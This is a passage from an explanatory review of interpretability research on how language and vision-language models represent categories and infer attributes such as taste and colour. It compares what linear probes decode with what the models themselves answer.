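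They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and measured similarity in two ways, using embeddings of word meanings and embeddings based on people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. The models gave the answer that taxonomy requires for 79–90% of the pairs. Their probability of answering "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26–0.42 for the word embeddings and 0.59–0.68 for the human judgements. These correlations are partly a product of the design, since members are usually more similar to their category than the non-members are. Individual answers from Gemma 2 9B show both effects more clearly:

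| If garden tools are daxable, are these? | Garden tool? | Similarity | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The model extended the property to hoses more readily than to spears, even though spears are more similar to garden tools, so category membership matters. But it also favoured "yes" for spears. People show a similar effect. In a 1998 experiment that Rodriguez and colleagues cite, people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

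#### Intervening on the category judgement

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for the judgement that one thing is a kind of another. They used *distributed alignment search*, which learns which part of an internal vector plays a proposed role. They ran a model on a question about birds and orchids, for which the answer should be "no", and replaced that part of its vector with the corresponding part from a question about birds and robins. If the part carries the judgement, the answer should change to "yes".

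With the human-based measure of similarity, the intervention had the expected result for 80–85% of the test pairs. On the difficult pairs, which combined dissimilar members with similar non-members, the rate fell to 63–67%. With the word embeddings, it fell less, from 86–90% to 81–85%. As a control, the researchers tried to make the same interventions produce arbitrary words in place of "yes" and "no", and this always worked less well.

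In another version of the experiment, the researchers selected the part of the vector using only similar members and dissimilar non-members, so category membership and similarity always coincided. Success rates again fell substantially on the difficult pairs for all four models. Training a probe on plums and chairs creates the same ambiguity, and in this version too the method tended to detect the broader resemblance.

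Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle taxonomy and similarity. The lower success rates may partly reflect the models' mistakes, because if a model classifies spears as garden tools, the vector a researcher copies from it will carry that error. In either case, the models infer properties from categories without a probe. But the question states that birds are daxable, so the experiment shows that a model can apply a given premise about a category. It doesn't show that the model has stored the fact that fruits are sweet.

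#### Properties learned in training

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models can also learn such inferences from their training text. They invented eight entities, arranged them in nested groups, and gave each group its own invented properties. They then mixed sentences about these entities into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 language models. The text never named the groups, so a model could learn the groups only from which entities shared properties.

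The text also mentioned an extra property for one entity but never for its closest relative. As training went on, the models assigned the relative a higher probability of having this property than of having the extra properties of entities in other groups. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, this difference disappeared. The models had therefore formed categories from attributes and used those categories to predict new attributes.

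The preference was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models memorised individual facts faster, and suggest that this reduces their need for categories. *Latent Taxonomies* used only small, perfectly regular hierarchies, so it cannot show how strongly current models depend on real-world categories that have exceptions.

A model can also store an attribute object by object. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes small models that learned which of ten shapes went with each noun. A linear probe recovered the right shape in 99.2% of cases with training nouns, compared with 11.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The models did not generalise this well, so accurate decoding for known objects need not mean that a model has learned a rule it can apply to new ones.

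These experiments make it harder to decide what counts as a probe error. If a model has wrongly inferred that an unfamiliar sour fruit is sweet, a probe that outputs "sweet" has correctly decoded what the model inferred, but its output is still scored as an error.

### From object names to categories

An experiment with pictures shows more directly how a model can supply a link missing from its training data. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, to a language model. They froze both and trained only a small network between them to convert the encoder's output into input for the language model. The training questions, such as "Is there a koala in this image?", were about 1,216 specific kinds of object from the THINGS dataset.

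In the strictest version, the training questions never asked about any of the 53 broader categories. The researchers then asked the system about these categories in new photographs, for instance whether a photograph showed an animal. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, the system reached an F1 score of 78.4, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers and over categories. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2. In tests with smaller versions, language models with random weights scored close to chance. The knowledge that koalas are animals must therefore have come from the language model's earlier training on text.

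The system could have worked by a simple rule that turns "koala" into "animal" whatever a koala looks like. To test this, Xu and colleagues retrained it with the wrong photographs for each name:

| Photographs used in training | Example | F1 on broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "crow" with crows | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a category | "crow" with penguins | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | "crow" with kayaks | 50.0 |

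Shuffling within categories did not lower the score, but shuffling across them reduced it to about chance. The language model contained the same information that crows are birds in all three cases, but this helped only if the photographs for different birds resembled each other. The system also did better on categories whose members looked more alike, while how well the language model had learned a category from text made no measurable difference.

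In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues swapped whole categories, for example pairing the names of birds with photographs of school supplies. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the same data without the swap, a difference that was not statistically significant. A category therefore has to look coherent but need not look like the real one.

Xu and colleagues studied categories rather than attributes such as taste, but their design would suit attributes well. A researcher could train the connecting network only on the names of foods, then ask whether the food in a new photograph is sweet. Correct answers would show that the system has information about sweetness, since this training included no taste labels. Comparing sweet and sour fruits would show whether that information goes beyond a general association between fruit and sweetness.

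### Whether the model uses the attribute

When people recognise an object, an attribute they infer from it can affect what they see. Hansen et al. (2006), in *Memory Modulates Color Appearance*, asked people to adjust the colour of a banana on a screen until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, the opposite of yellow, because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Plain spots of light and random patterns, which have no typical colour, did not produce this effect.

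For models, a probe's accuracy can differ greatly from what the model itself answers. Chen and colleagues asked three models that combine images and text for the typical colour of the objects in the greyscale photographs, and also trained probes on the vectors inside each model's language part:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.6 | 40.6 |
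| PaliGemma | 4.1 | 43.2 |

PaliGemma named the typical colour 4.1% of the time, while a probe could predict it from the model's vectors about ten times as often. Always answering "white" would have scored well above 4.1%, so the low score suggests a problem with how the model processed or answered the question, and it doesn't prove that PaliGemma fails to use the colour information. Molmo's good answers don't show that it uses the information the probe found either, because it could name the object first and then retrieve the colour as a fact about the word.

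To find out what information a model uses, a researcher has to change its internal state. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's own answer, for properties such as sentiment and truthfulness. Many features contributed to only one. Removing those that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the model's answer, although in one case it lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10. The answer changed every time the features that contributed only to it were removed, while the probe's score stayed almost the same.

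The same method could test whether a language model judges sweetness from an object's category or from a separate representation of taste. If removing the features behind a "fruit" probe changes the model's answers about whether plums are sweet, the model relies at least partly on the category. If those answers change only when the researcher removes features specific to a taste probe, the model uses the separate representation.
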